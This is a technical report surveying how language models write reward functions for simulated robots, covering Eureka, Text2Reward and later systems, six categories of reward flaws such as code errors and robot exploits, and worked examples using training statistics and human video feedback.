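# Finding and fixing flaws in rewards written by language models: human feedback, policy rollouts and automated reflection

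## How language models write rewards, and six ways the rewards go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or learner, observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces the numbers is called the reward function. Since about 2023, researchers have had large language models write this rule as ordinary code from a sentence describing the task. The learner in this work is usually a simulated robot. The first version of the code is often flawed, and researchers can find the flaws through automatic summaries of training statistics, comments from people who watch the robot on video, corrections in conversation, and software that judges recorded behaviour.

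### Rewards, policies and rollouts

Training produces a policy, which maps what the learner observes to what it does. Many of these experiments use the humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot. Its observations include torso height, velocity and joint angles, and each action is a set of 21 numbers that drive the joints. A rollout is one recorded run of a policy, kept either as a video or as a list of states and actions, called a trajectory.

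The obvious reward is one point for success and nothing otherwise. The usual explanation for why it works badly, given in *TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), is that the signal is sparse and comes late. A robot arm that starts out moving at random will almost never lift a cube, so nearly every attempt scores zero and the learner can't tell which movements were better. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a grid puzzle in which the learner must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At the end of training, the same algorithm finished the puzzle 2.3% of the time with the success-only reward and every time with hand-written bonuses for the steps along the way.

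Adding such bonuses is called shaping. Xie and colleagues reproduce an expert-written example, a reward for lifting a cube. Its first term is 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance from gripper to cube, so it rises smoothly towards 1 as the gripper gets closer. A successful grasp adds 0.25. Once the robot holds the cube, a third term adds the fraction of the target height it has reached. The learner can therefore increase its reward at every stage, long before its first success.

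Shaping can also change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell described a form in 1999 that avoids this. Each state gets a score Φ, and moving from state s to state s′ earns a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the factor by which the learner discounts later rewards. Over a rollout of T steps, the discounted sum of these rewards reduces to γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start). If Φ is zero at the end, the sum depends only on where the robot started, so it cannot favour one behaviour over another. Rewards written by language models need not take this form, and Wang and colleagues note that theirs are not guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. For example, a bonus given on every step can favour long runs or delaying the end of the task.

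People also find it hard to design rewards. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the rewards they designed were sub-optimal.

### The reward design problem

Ma and colleagues state the problem formally, adapting a definition by Singh, Lewis and Barto from 2010. It has four ingredients:

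- a world model M, meaning the states, the actions and the rule by which actions change states;
- a space of possible reward functions;
- a learning algorithm A_M, which takes a reward function R and returns a trained policy;
- a fitness function F, which gives any policy a single number.

The designer can access F only by submitting policies and seeing their scores. The language model receives a sentence describing the task and must write reward code R that maximizes F(A_M(R)).

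The expression, read from the inside out, describes training a policy on a reward and then scoring the policy. A reward therefore counts as good only if this learning algorithm, with these settings, turns it into a good policy. Ma and colleagues point out that the same reward can perform very differently when the settings change.

F defines what counts as good performance. In Ma and colleagues' humanoid task, the instruction is to run as fast as possible, and F is the current distance minus the previous distance, which is in effect forward speed. In their two-handed manipulation tasks, F is a yes-or-no test, such as whether the robot has opened a pair of scissors past a certain angle. Scores like these can be used to rank policies, but they can't be used to tell why one failed. Anything F leaves out, such as gait or wear on the joints, doesn't affect which reward the system chooses. Ma and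 colleagues concede that F may not match what people intend, and that open-ended tasks may have no F.

### The generation loop

Eureka is the clearest example of the loop that most later work follows. The prompt contains the task sentence and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot observes; a script removes the rest. The model, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, is told to write a Python function that returns the total reward and each reward component separately. It writes 16 such functions. Eureka trains a policy on each one that runs, scores the policies with F and keeps the best. It then sends the model the winning function and a reward reflection, which is a text summary of how each component and the fitness score changed during training, and the model writes 16 revisions.

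Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times for each task, with five such rounds per search, allowing up to 400 candidate rewards. At each revision the model receives only the latest winning reward and its summary. The edits can be small. In a published example, for a robot hand that turns an object, the model raises a constant from 20 to 30, replaces a raw distance with an exponential of it, and adds a penalty on spinning. Revision helped in these experiments, where two rounds of 16 candidates beat a single round of 32 first attempts. The final rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, as measured by the benchmarks' own fitness functions.

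Other systems vary parts of this loop. Language to Rewards, from earlier in 2023, had the model set the parameters of ready-made reward terms, whereas Eureka lets it write reward code freely. Xie and colleagues' Text2Reward replaces the simulator's source code with a compact description in Python classes prepared by an expert. After training, a person comments on videos of the result. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a separate analyzer module that passes the best candidate's code and metrics to the model, in a single conversation that continues throughout the search.

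*MLREF* (2026) edits a reward one module at a time, and each module has a specification and code. The language model can add a module, change only a module's code, or rewrite both its code and specification. This separates a sensible module with bad code from one that was a bad idea, a distinction that is easy to lose when the model rewrites the whole reward function at once.

### Evidence, judge and editor

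*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field of feedback in words. It sorts feedback by when it acts (when someone defines the task, while a model is reasoning, or during training) rather than by its source or form. Eureka and Text2Reward both fall under reward code generation. This grouping is reasonable for mapping the field but less useful for predicting whether a particular flaw will be found, because the two systems use different information and rely on different judges.

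To do that, it helps to ask what evidence someone looks at (code, statistics or rollouts), who judges it, and who edits the reward. The answers can differ between steps of the same system.

| Step | Evidence | Judge | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka: choosing a winner | behaviour of the trained policies | fitness function | none; the top score wins |
| Eureka: reward reflection | training statistics | language model | language model |
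| Text2Reward: running the code | the code and its error messages | Python interpreter | language model |
| Text2Reward: human critique | rollout videos and the learning curve | a person | language model |
| Wang and colleagues: diagnostics | success rate and mean reward from a short training run | fixed threshold rules | language model |

A rollout is only evidence, and a metric, a person or a model must judge it to catch a flaw. Eureka runs every policy it trains, so if a humanoid hops on one leg, the simulator computes that hop many times. But the metric F measures only how far the humanoid advances, so the record that the language model receives doesn't show the hop.

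The editor also matters, because a correct diagnosis can still lead to a bad repair. In Text2Reward's experiments, the person giving feedback saw the video and the learning curve but no code, so the model alone had to turn "the robot should let go of the cube" into a working reward term. The model does not have to write the first draft, however. Ma and colleagues also started Eureka from rewards written by human experts, and on every task they tried this way, the revised rewards beat both the experts' originals and the rewards Eureka wrote from scratch.

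### Six flaws

The six categories below are this report's own, and no paper uses exactly these names. Each example is about a humanoid that should run forward. The code is invented, except for the last fitness formula, which comes from Eureka.

A code error stops the reward code from running.

```
# reward forward speed
reward = self.torso_speed      # the simulator has no such attribute
```

An unlearnable term runs but gives the learner no usable signal, because it is flat or far too small.

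```
# keep the torso upright (tilt in radians)
upright = exp(-50 * tilt)      # 0.0000003 at a tilt of 0.3
```

An untrained humanoid wobbles by much more than that, so the term stays at practically zero and never rewards a slightly smaller wobble.

A wrong variable is a component that reads a quantity other than the one its comment names.

```
# reward forward speed
reward = velocity[:, 2]        # index 2 is the vertical axis
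```

This reward encourages jumping. The published Eureka example of the hand turning an object has a similar flaw, in which a term uses the right quantity but changes with it in the wrong direction. Its penalty on angular velocity ω starts at ω = 0.5 and equals 0.2·exp(−5(ω − 0.5)), so it is largest just above the threshold and shrinks to almost nothing as the object spins faster. Comparing the label with the formula reveals the mistake in both cases.

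A missing requirement is something the user wanted that neither the instruction nor the reward states.

```
# instruction: run as fast as possible
reward = forward_speed         # the user also wanted a natural gait
```

Here the code does exactly what the instruction asks. Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot told to open a cabinet, which it can do by pulling either the handle or the edge of the door. The user would prefer the handle because pulling it avoids damaging the furniture, but the instruction didn't mention this.

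An exploit is behaviour that earns high reward without doing the task as intended. The other common name is reward hacking.

```
# run forward and stay on your feet
reward = forward_speed + 5 * is_upright
```

Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot falls. Standing still for the whole episode earns a total reward of 5,000. Sprinting at a speed of 4 and falling after 300 steps earns 2,700, so a learner that finds both behaviors will stand still.

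A wrong yardstick is a fitness function that itself misstates what people want.

```
# score for choosing between candidate rewards
fitness = current_distance - previous_distance
```

A lurching run that covers more ground gets a higher fitness score than a steady one. Fixing the reward alone doesn't solve this, because even if someone adds a term for smooth gait, the selection step will discard the improved reward as soon as another candidate produces a faster, rougher run. This flaw is also harder to detect than the exploit above, where the robot that stands still has a high reward and near-zero fitness, a mismatch that software can spot. When the fitness measure is wrong, reward and fitness can both be high, and only someone who looks at the behaviour can see the problem.

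Wang and colleagues name three types of failure, which cover four of the six. "Reward flooding", in which rewards on every step outweigh the reward for finishing, leads to exploits: one generated function gave 0.02 for each forward step, and the learner walked in circles and finished about 5% of the time. "Semantic/API misunderstanding" covers both code errors and wrong variables, since a model that misunderstands the interface may use a field that does not exist or mistake the meaning of one that does. "Weak shaping" covers unlearnable terms that are too small. They have no type for a missing requirement or a wrong yardstick, probably because their main tasks are puzzles with a clear finish, where the environment reports success.

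### Code errors come first

Code errors are the easiest of the six to find, because the check needs neither training nor a person. Text2Reward runs each new function in a Python interpreter. If the function crashes, Text2Reward sends the error message back to the language model to repair the code, and repeats this until the function runs. Xie and colleagues report that this cut the error rate from 10% to near zero.

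They also checked by hand 100 functions written without that help from prompts with no worked example, and 100 from prompts with one. Thirteen of the first set failed, and ten of the second. Only three in each set had faulty syntax or mismatched array shapes. In most of the other failures, the model had used an attribute that belonged to a different object, or invented one. GPT-4 could write Python well enough in 2023, but it made mistakes about what this simulator contained.

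Eureka deals with functions that fail to run by drawing 16 samples at a time. If each function fails with probability p, and the draws are independent, all 16 fail with probability p¹⁶. At p = 0.5 that is about 1 in 65,000, but at p = 0.9 it is still 19%. The method therefore depends on a prompt that makes working code reasonably likely, and Eureka's prompt forbids any input variable that the environment does not define. Ma and colleagues found at least one working function among the first 16 in every environment they tried. The broken functions add little work, because Eureka would draw 16 anyway to search for a good reward. Text2Reward develops one function at a time, so repairing a broken function is the natural choice for it.

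Wang and colleagues test each function on dummy inputs in a restricted sandbox and, if it fails, let the model retry up to three times with the error message. When their prompt documented the interface in full, every initial and final function from Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed the checks on syntax and interface use, although DeepSeek's model had 29 revisions rejected in between. With newer models and a complete description of the interface, code errors can now mostly be fixed with a few extra model calls.

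An interpreter can't detect that a reward is wrong if its code runs. The line that rewards vertical speed under a comment about forward speed raises no error and returns a number for any dummy input, so the reward function goes on to training with the other candidates.

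## Reading the training statistics: automated reward reflection

Once a reward function runs, training provides the next evidence about it, which Eureka condenses into the reward reflection. Nobody has to read the statistics or watch the robot, and a complete search took Ma and colleagues less than a day on eight graphics processors. The statistics work well for finding a reward component that never changes or that outweighs all the others, but they are of little use when they look good and the robot still behaves badly.

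### How Eureka builds the summary

Each reward function returns the total reward that the learner trains on and a dictionary of its named components. Eureka logs the components separately because growth in one can hide a collapse in another when only the total is recorded.

Eureka records the values at regular intervals, for example every 300 training epochs for the robot hands and every 100 for the humanoid. In the summary, each component has one line with ten values in order of time, one per checkpoint, followed by the maximum, mean and minimum. Two more lines give the fitness score and the episode length. The fitness values are averages over the many copies of the robot that the simulator runs in parallel.

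Below the numbers, the prompt contains three rules:

- If success stays near zero throughout, the model must rewrite the whole reward function.
- If a component hardly changes, the learner cannot optimize it as written, and the model may rescale it, rewrite it or drop it.
- If one component is far larger than the rest, the model must rescale it.

The model has to go through the components one by one before it writes any code.

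Eureka trains a policy only once with each of the 16 candidate rewards, so a candidate can win through one lucky training run. In the published examples, a candidate's score is the highest fitness value recorded during training, so a candidate whose policy peaks early and then collapses keeps its peak score.

After five rounds, Eureka returns the best reward from any round. But each new round starts from the previous round's winner, even if an earlier winner scored higher. Since the model is given nothing older, it can repeat an edit that failed two rounds ago. Ma and colleagues say that using only the previous round is standard for this kind of search and report that it works well in practice.

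*MLREF* disputes this. It reports that Eureka's results swing sharply from round to round, and attributes the swings to rewriting whole functions, which loses good components. Its own method discards any new version that falls more than a set margin below the best so far. If none survives, it goes back to the previous set of modules and adds the failed attempts to the next summary. It also calculates part of the diagnosis by correlating each module's reward during training with the performance curve, allowing for a delay, and combining the result with the language model's own weights. The correlation is only a hint, since a module's reward can rise alongside performance without causing the improvement. On 17 tasks, the paper reports gains of 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation over its baselines.

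### A worked example: the kettle

One of Eureka's two-handed tasks is to hold a kettle in one hand and a bucket in the other, and to pour. Ma and colleagues started this search from the benchmark's expert-written reward, which depends on three distances:

- R, the distances from the five right fingertips to the kettle's handle, added up;
- L, the same sum for the left fingertips and the bucket's handle;
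- d, the distance from the kettle's spout to the bucket's handle.

The reward is 1 + U − R − L. The lifting term U equals 0.5 − 2d when R and L are both below 0.7, and zero otherwise. Since R and L are sums over five fingertips, the threshold requires each hand's fingertips to be within about 0.14 on average.

After training on this reward, the summary contained these numbers:

| Line in the summary | First value | Last value | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
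|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting term U | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Right-hand distance R | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| Left-hand distance L | 1.47 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 3.57 |
| Success rate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The right hand reached its handle. The left hand got closer and then stalled at a mean distance of 0.88, above the threshold of 0.7. At that distance U is zero however well the robot holds the kettle, so the learner usually received no signal about the actual task. The recorded mean of U was 0.03, far below the 0.4 it gives at d = 0.05.

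A second problem with the formula is that U is negative whenever d is above 0.25. Suppose the spout is 0.4 from the bucket and the left hand moves in from 0.88 to just under 0.7. The robot gains 0.18 for the shorter distance, but U switches on with a value of −0.3, so the total reward falls by 0.12. At that point the reward discourages the robot from reaching for the bucket. The negative values in the lifting line fit this explanation, but the summary has no line for d, and an average near zero doesn't show how often the threshold was met or what reward the robot received when it was.

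The language model changed the reward to

5U′ − 3(1 − e^(−0.1R)) − 2(1 − e^(−0.1L)),

where U′ is 1 − 2d under the same condition that R and L are both below 0.7. Putting the mean distances, R = 0.41 and L = 0.88, into both formulas gives:

| Term | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 | 0 |
| Right hand | −0.41 | −0.12 |
| Left hand | −0.88 | −0.17 |
| Lifting, since L is above 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
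| Total | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Lifting if both hands are close and d = 0.4 | −0.30 | 1.00 |
| Lifting if both hands are close and d = 0.05 | 0.40 | 4.50 |

The robot's usual position happens to earn the same total as before, but moving the left hand a little closer can now earn it more. With the spout at 0.4, crossing the threshold used to lower the reward by 0.12 and now raises it by about 1.03. The penalties for distance have also shrunk, so the lifting term dominates as soon as it switches on.

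The success rate rose from 0.11 to 0.91. The 0.11 is the published figure for the expert's reward, and it is probably higher than the 0.01 in the summary because Ma and colleagues average final scores over five training runs. In its written explanation, the model cited the small lifting term and the near-zero success but didn't mention the threshold, which it left at 0.7. It also disregarded the first rule, under which it should have rewritten the whole function. The model used the statistics to find the right term, but didn't identify the cause. It changed several things at once, and no experiment separated their effects, but the arithmetic suggests that most of the improvement came from the larger lifting bonus.

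### What a flat line can mean

In another task, CatchUnderarm, two hands pass an object from one palm to the other. The expert's reward was e^(−10d − 0.2θ), where d is now the object's distance from its goal and θ its rotation away from the goal orientation, in radians. During training d fell from 0.41 to 0.21, while θ stayed between 2.16 and 2.27. Because θ had barely changed, the model proposed making the rotation term more sensitive and keeping the distance term the same.

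Its new formula simplifies to e^(−12.5d − 0.1θ), which does neither. It halves the weight on rotation and raises the weight on distance by a quarter. Success nevertheless rose from 0.33 to 0.64, probably because the fitness function for this task checks only whether the object is within 0.03 of its goal and ignores rotation. The edit accidentally brought the reward closer to the fitness function. The new code also still logs the raw angle under the name of the rotation reward, so the next summary would not contain the value of the term the model had just edited.

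The CatchUnderarm term was flat because the robot never learned to control rotation. In a task where a single hand turns an object to a target orientation, the rotation reward also stayed flat, between 0.30 and 0.34 after the first checkpoint, even though the number of successes in a row rose from 0.83 to 8.83. The average reward probably never improved because the simulator sets a new target each time the hand reaches the old one. Following the second rule literally would have meant rescaling or dropping the term the hand was learning from. The model rated the term adequate, kept it, and added a penalty on fast spinning with the same inverted shape as the penalty described earlier. The score rose from 9.29 to 10.43, but that difference could be chance because each version had only one training run.

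One early reward for the humanoid included a tracking component that was exactly zero at every checkpoint, and the model rightly removed it. The next version had a posture component, e^h for torso height h, which started at 3.26 and ended at 3.27. The humanoid starts upright, and an episode is short if it falls, so this term may have been satisfied from the beginning. The speed component had grown to 204. The model changed posture to e^(h/10) and speed to e^(v/5), which brings the two down to roughly 1.1 and 2.9. That follows the third rule, but it also makes posture flatter, shrinking the gap between its lowest and highest recorded values from 0.31 to about 0.01. The humanoid's score still rose from 3.79 to 4.37 after the edit, which also added a penalty on energy use.

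The rule about oversized components also has exceptions. A very large term does not harm the score when it measures the same thing as the fitness function. Ma and colleagues print a successful cabinet-opening reward that includes the term e^(20x), where x is how far the drawer is open. At the success threshold of 0.39, this term is worth about 2,400, while no other term can exceed 1. The reward's normalized score was 11.98, on a scale where 0 is a policy trained directly on the fitness function and 1 is a policy trained on the expert's reward.

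The three rules are therefore reasonable signs that a closer look is needed, but they work poorly as automatic triggers because, in these examples, understanding a line in the summary usually required reading the code.

### Diagnosis compared with more attempts

Ma and colleagues tested whether Eureka needs the training statistics, since it draws so many samples that it might succeed without them. They cut the feedback to the fitness values alone. The average normalized score across the nine tasks of one benchmark fell by 28.6%, with larger drops on tasks with more variables to observe. This is good evidence that the fuller feedback helps, but it is less clear which part helps, because the reduced prompt may have lost the three rules as well as the component values.

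Their other comparison, in which two rounds of 16 attempts beat 32 first attempts, tests revision as a whole. In the second round the model has the winning code as well as the summary, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the statistics. It also covers two rounds rather than five. Revision clearly mattered to the main result, though. First-round rewards did worse than the experts' on average, and the final ones did better, with an average normalized improvement of 52% when each task's score was limited to between 0 and 3.

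In 2026, Wang and colleagues examined the question more closely, using small training budgets and puzzles with a clear finish. They trained a policy for 500 episodes on each draft reward, then applied fixed rules to its mean reward and success rate. A mean reward above 0.5 with success below 20% triggered a warning about reward hacking, and values below 0.1 for both triggered a warning that the shaping was too weak. The language model received its old code, these numbers and any warnings, and revised the reward up to three times before a full run of 3,000 episodes. A third rule, for stalled learning, needed more than 1,000 episodes, so it never applied in the short runs.

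They identified the failure types by reading the generated code. They describe reward flooding and misunderstood interfaces as recurring and weak shaping as rarer, but give no counts, so we can't use their study to estimate how often each flaw occurs.

They did run unusually thorough comparisons. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on DoorKey-8×8 (the key-and-door puzzle from the previous section) and KeyCorridor, where the learner must also find its way along a corridor.

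| What the model received | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic prompt** | | |
| One draft, no revision | 58.3 | 31.2 |
| Three drafts, best one kept | 92.3 | 60.1 |
| Revision with success rate and mean reward only | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| The same, plus a fixed list of common failures | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| The same, plus warnings about this particular run | 97.6 | 86.7 |
| **Full description of the interface and general advice** | | |
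| One draft, no revision | 79.2 | 52.1 |
| Revision with warnings | 94.6 | 46.5 |
| Two drafts and two revisions, no warnings | 98.4 | 61.7 |

A model given only its success rate and mean reward did about as well as one that never revised, and rather worse on KeyCorridor. Most of the improvement came with a list of common failures that was the same for every run. Warnings specific to each run added 10 and 16 points, but results varied so much between random seeds that these differences could be noise.

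In one published DoorKey run, the first draft of the reward gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps earned as much reward as opening the door. The short training run reached 29% success, which is too high to trigger either warning under the published thresholds. The model removed the per-step bonus anyway, and the fixed list contained an instruction not to use such bonuses. Success reached 67% after that revision, 78% after the next, and 99% in the final run.

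If general advice accounts for so much of the improvement, the model can have it before writing the first draft. The lower part of the table shows this setup, where the single draft and the revised version start from the same code and advice. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The largest gain from revision with Opus 5 was on KeyCorridor, from 84.2% to 99.9%, but six of the ten seeds were ties. DeepSeek's first drafts already solved DoorKey 99.5% of the time. None of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

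The last row of the table is the fairest test of diagnosis against search. Wang and colleagues built a miniature version of Eureka's approach, in which the model writes two drafts and revises the better one twice using only the numbers. The best of the four versions then gets the full training run. This uses four model calls and 4,500 episodes, the same as the maximum for diagnosis. Search had the higher average on both puzzles, by 3.8 and 15.2 points, though neither difference was statistically clear. There is therefore no good evidence that diagnosis beats search when both have the same limits. Diagnosis may still be the better choice when each training run takes a lot of compute, but these experiments don't show it.

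False warnings can also make rewards worse. In a small rerun with three seeds, KeyCorridor improved from 71% to 100% when Wang and colleagues switched off the reward-hacking rule, which had apparently been triggering needless rewrites. The rule failed completely on two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Those tasks have no end goal, so the recorded success rate was always zero, even though the mean reward on HalfCheetah was around 2,000. As a result, every revision came with a reward-hacking warning, and the model kept removing terms that worked. Replacing the rule with a check on whether returns were rising or falling stopped the false alarms but didn't clearly improve the robots' performance. Hopper mostly needed more training. With the same total of 1,600 episodes, training on its ordinary reward reached a return of 882, compared with 525 for the original diagnostic method.

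### Exploits that raise the fitness score

The reward-hacking rule flags high reward with low success, as with the humanoid that stands still to collect its bonus. This pattern does not appear when the exploit also improves the fitness score.

Two humanoids can move at the same speed of 4 and keep their torsos equally upright while one runs and the other hops on its left leg. If the reward has components for speed and posture, and fitness is forward speed, their summaries can match in every line. None of the three rules applies to either summary, because success isn't near zero, no component is flat at a useless value, and the components' sizes are balanced. Nothing in the summary would therefore lead the model to correct the hop.

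Logging more quantities helps only if someone has thought of the right ones. A log of the time each foot spends on the ground, for example, would reveal a humanoid that always hops on its left leg. But if half of the simulated copies hop on the left leg and half on the right, the averages for the two feet are equal. Separate numbers for each copy, or a few seconds of video, would show the hopping.

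Drawing more candidates makes this worse. Suppose a fitness score is the sum of real quality and a quirk that the metric wrongly rewards. The two vary independently among candidates, each with a standard deviation of σ, so the score has a standard deviation of √2·σ. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the top candidate's score about 2.5σ above average. Half of that, 1.25σ, comes from the quirk. A wider search increases both the quality and the quirk of the top candidate. If the quirk reduces quality, the top candidate may be worse than an ordinary one.

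Faults in reward code can also go unnoticed when the score is high. Ma and colleagues print a reward for the single-hand rotation task that scored 1.45 on their normalized scale, well above the expert's. One of its terms is supposed to bring the fingertips close to the object, but its value is 1, the maximum, at a distance of 0.2 and only 0.61 at 0.05. A separate penalty for staying more than 0.1 away partly offsets this mistake. On the trajectories from training, the reward's correlation with the expert's was −0.26. Ma and colleagues offer such cases as evidence that Eureka discovers principles that people would not think of. That is possible, but a high fitness score could also come from a reward with a coding mistake that happened not to matter, or from behaviour that the expert's reward was meant to prevent.

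When the fitness function is wrong, the error affects every part of the loop. In the kettle task, for example, the instruction is to pour water into the bucket, but the fitness function counts a success when the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket. A robot can therefore pass by holding a level kettle beside the bucket. The 0.91 in the worked example measures how often the robot brought the spout to the bucket, whether or not it poured any water.

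Other fitness functions in the same benchmark have similar problems. In a task where the robot must push two blocks to their goals, it gets half credit if only the left block arrives and none if only the right one does. In DoorOpenInward, the written instruction is to close an open door, but the success test requires the door-handle distance to be above 0.5, the reverse of the test in the door-closing tasks. Eureka would therefore choose a reward that trained the robot to open the door over one that trained it to follow the instruction.

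The language model might detect such a conflict, since it has the instruction. But it receives only the fitness values, not the formula used to compute them, and it does not help choose the winner. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues replace the automatic summary with a person's comments.

### When no person writes the fitness function

For a new task there may be no fitness function at all. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* presents a system called LEARN-Opt that has a language model write one. The user supplies a description of the robot and a task sentence, and no source code. The system then works as follows:

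1. The model writes a first batch of reward functions, and the simulator trains a policy on each and records the states and actions from test runs.
2. The model reasons step by step about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a numerical measure of it.
3. The model turns that measure into Python code, along with a second function that ranks the candidates by it.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has three such analyzers. Each picks its favourite candidate, and the majority decides.

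The system builds the three analyzers once, after the first batch, and keeps them for all five rounds of revision, each with eight candidates. In the feedback to the model, scores on the new measures replace Eureka's human-written fitness score.

The paper compares the two systems on five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano and running each complete search ten times. It evaluates the results with measures written by people, which only Eureka had access to during its search. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten rewards was comparable to or better than Eureka's best. The clearest difference was in the cabinet task, where Eureka failed almost completely. On the humanoid, neither system found a reward that consistently beat the simulator's original one.

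On average over ten runs, however, both systems did worse than the original human-written reward on all five tasks. A user who runs either system once should therefore expect a worse policy than the human-written reward would have produced. The paper proposes running the search many times and keeping the best result, but it uses the human-written measures to pick the best of the ten runs. Someone without a fitness function would have to choose another way, and the experiment doesn't show how well LEARN-Opt's own measures would identify the best run.

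Using three analyzers protects against independent mistakes. If each had an independent one-in-five chance of choosing a bad measure, two or more would do so only about one time in ten. But all three come from the same model and start from the same task sentence. Given "make the humanoid run forward as fast as possible", all three may well measure speed, and then they will all favor the fastest hop. The model also designs the measures from the descriptions, before anyone has examined what the trained robots do. LEARN-Opt records every joint position, which would reveal a hop, but an analyzer will detect it only if the model included a check for hopping when it wrote the measure.

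## Describing a failure seen on video: Text2Reward

Text2Reward repairs a reward using comments from a person who watches a video of the robot. That person can object to a humanoid's hop, for example, without having decided in advance what to measure. Without any human comments, Text2Reward's rewards did about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. Xie and colleagues then tried adding comments on two tasks where the first reward had led to unsatisfactory robot behavior.

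### The procedure

After each complete training run, the user sees the videos and the learning curve but no code. The user then writes a comment that describes what the robot does now and suggests an improvement. Text2Reward pastes both parts into a fixed prompt, below the code that produced the behaviour, with an instruction to reconsider which steps are missing or wrong. The model returns a new reward function, and training starts again.

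Users can describe the behaviour just by watching the video. Their suggestion can be equally plain ("it should let go"), but it can also be about the reward itself, which requires some knowledge of how rewards work. Xie and colleagues intend the procedure for people with no background in programming or reinforcement learning.

According to Text2Reward, comments should help in two situations. The user may have left out a preference, as in the example of the cabinet handle and the door edge, or the instruction may ask for too much at once. For example, "Clean up the desk" gives a learner a long job and little guidance. A follow-up about picking up the items and storing them in the drawer works more like a plan than a correction, because it breaks the job into steps that a reward can score separately.

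### Stack Cube

In Stack Cube, a robot arm must reach cube A, grasp it, place it on cube B and let go, leaving cube A at rest. Xie and colleagues generated three first drafts of the reward with a zero-shot prompt, which contains no worked example, and three with a few-shot prompt, which here contains one expert-written reward for a similar task. They then gave two rounds of feedback.

With few-shot drafts, the success rate rose from zero to about one, and training converged faster. The improvement was much smaller with zero-shot drafts. Xie and colleagues show it as a learning curve and describe it only as less pronounced.

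They also print one full sequence of comments and code. Condensed, the first reward in it was:

```
success = is_obj_on_target and is_obj_static and not is_grasped
if success:
    return 5
reward = reaching              # up to 1, gripper close to cube A
if is_grasped:
    reward += 1 + placing      # placing: up to 1, cube A close to its goal
return reward
```

The trained robot picked up cube A, put it on cube B and kept holding it. The user described this and added: "The robot should release cube A after stacking it onto cube B." In response the model changed the line that defines success:

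```
- success = is_obj_on_target and is_obj_static and not is_grasped
+ success = is_obj_on_target and is_obj_static
```

The robot now earned 5 for a cube at rest in the right place and another 5 once it had let go. The model also added a penalty of 3 for gripping a cube that is already in place. With the gripper right at the cube, so that the distance terms are near their maximum, the reward per step works out as follows:

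| Cube A is on cube B and is | First reward | After the comment |
|---|---|---|
| held, at rest | 3 | 5 |
| released, at rest | 5 | 10 |
| held, still moving | 3 | 0 |
| released, still moving | 1 | 1 |

The instruction said to let go of the cube, and the first reward function already gave a higher reward for a released cube than for a held one. The learner probably kept holding on because releasing the cube anywhere except at rest at the goal cut the reward from as much as 3 to 1 or less. It therefore had a strong incentive to grip the cube and few chances to discover the reward of 5 for releasing it at rest at the goal. After the comment, letting go of a resting cube raised the reward by 5 per step instead of 2. This explanation is inferred from the reward values, and no experiment tested the changes one at a time.

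The new code had its own mistake. It put a bonus of 3 for releasing the cube in a branch that runs only while the robot is gripping it, so the robot could never collect the bonus, and only the matching penalty had any effect. Nobody could have noticed this on video, and the user didn't see the code.

After retraining, the robot sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The second comment was "Please write denser reward to complete the task more stably." "Denser" is reinforcement learning jargon for more shaping, and someone without a background in the field would be unlikely to use it. The comment also leaves out how the robot failed, for example whether the cube fell or the gripper knocked it over.

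The model responded by adding several terms to the reward. One rewards the robot for keeping its grip until the cube is in place, which makes sense. Another rewards an empty gripper for moving towards the top of cube B, although it has no reason to go there until it has picked up cube A. The unreachable release bonus remained in the code, slightly changed.

### Ant Lie Down

The instruction for the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, was "Control the Ant to lie down." It didn't specify which way up the body should be. With the first policy, the Ant lay the wrong way up for the user, who commented that "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up". The model rewrote the reward, and with the next policy the Ant lay down as the user wanted.

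The orientation was truly a missing requirement, since neither the instruction nor the task's name specifies it. One sentence of feedback was enough to supply it, even though the sentence wasn't very clear, because a torso with its top down also has its bottom up. The model may simply have reversed whatever the old code did, which would have been a sensible guess.

Xie and colleagues present this as a single case and report no success rate after the comment. In a separate test of first drafts, they watched 100 rollouts of Ant Lie Down and counted 98 as successes. They may have used a different draft there, but the number is still a useful warning that a robot can pass almost every time when judged only on whether it lies down, and still disappoint a user who cares which side is up.

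### From a symptom to a line of code

A viewer compares the robot's behavior with what they wanted, part of which may be in neither the code nor the training statistics. This is why a short comment could specify the Ant's orientation, and why visible failures, such as when the robot fails to release a cube, are easy to report.

Finding the cause is much harder, because different faults in the code can look the same on video. One of the zero-shot rewards that Xie and colleagues print, for opening a cabinet door, gives 1 point on every step in which the door is still. This bonus makes sense once the door is open, but the code also gives it while the door is closed. Another term adds 0.4 for each radian of opening, so when the robot moves the door, it loses the 1-point bonus for that step, which is more than it gains per step from having opened the door a little.

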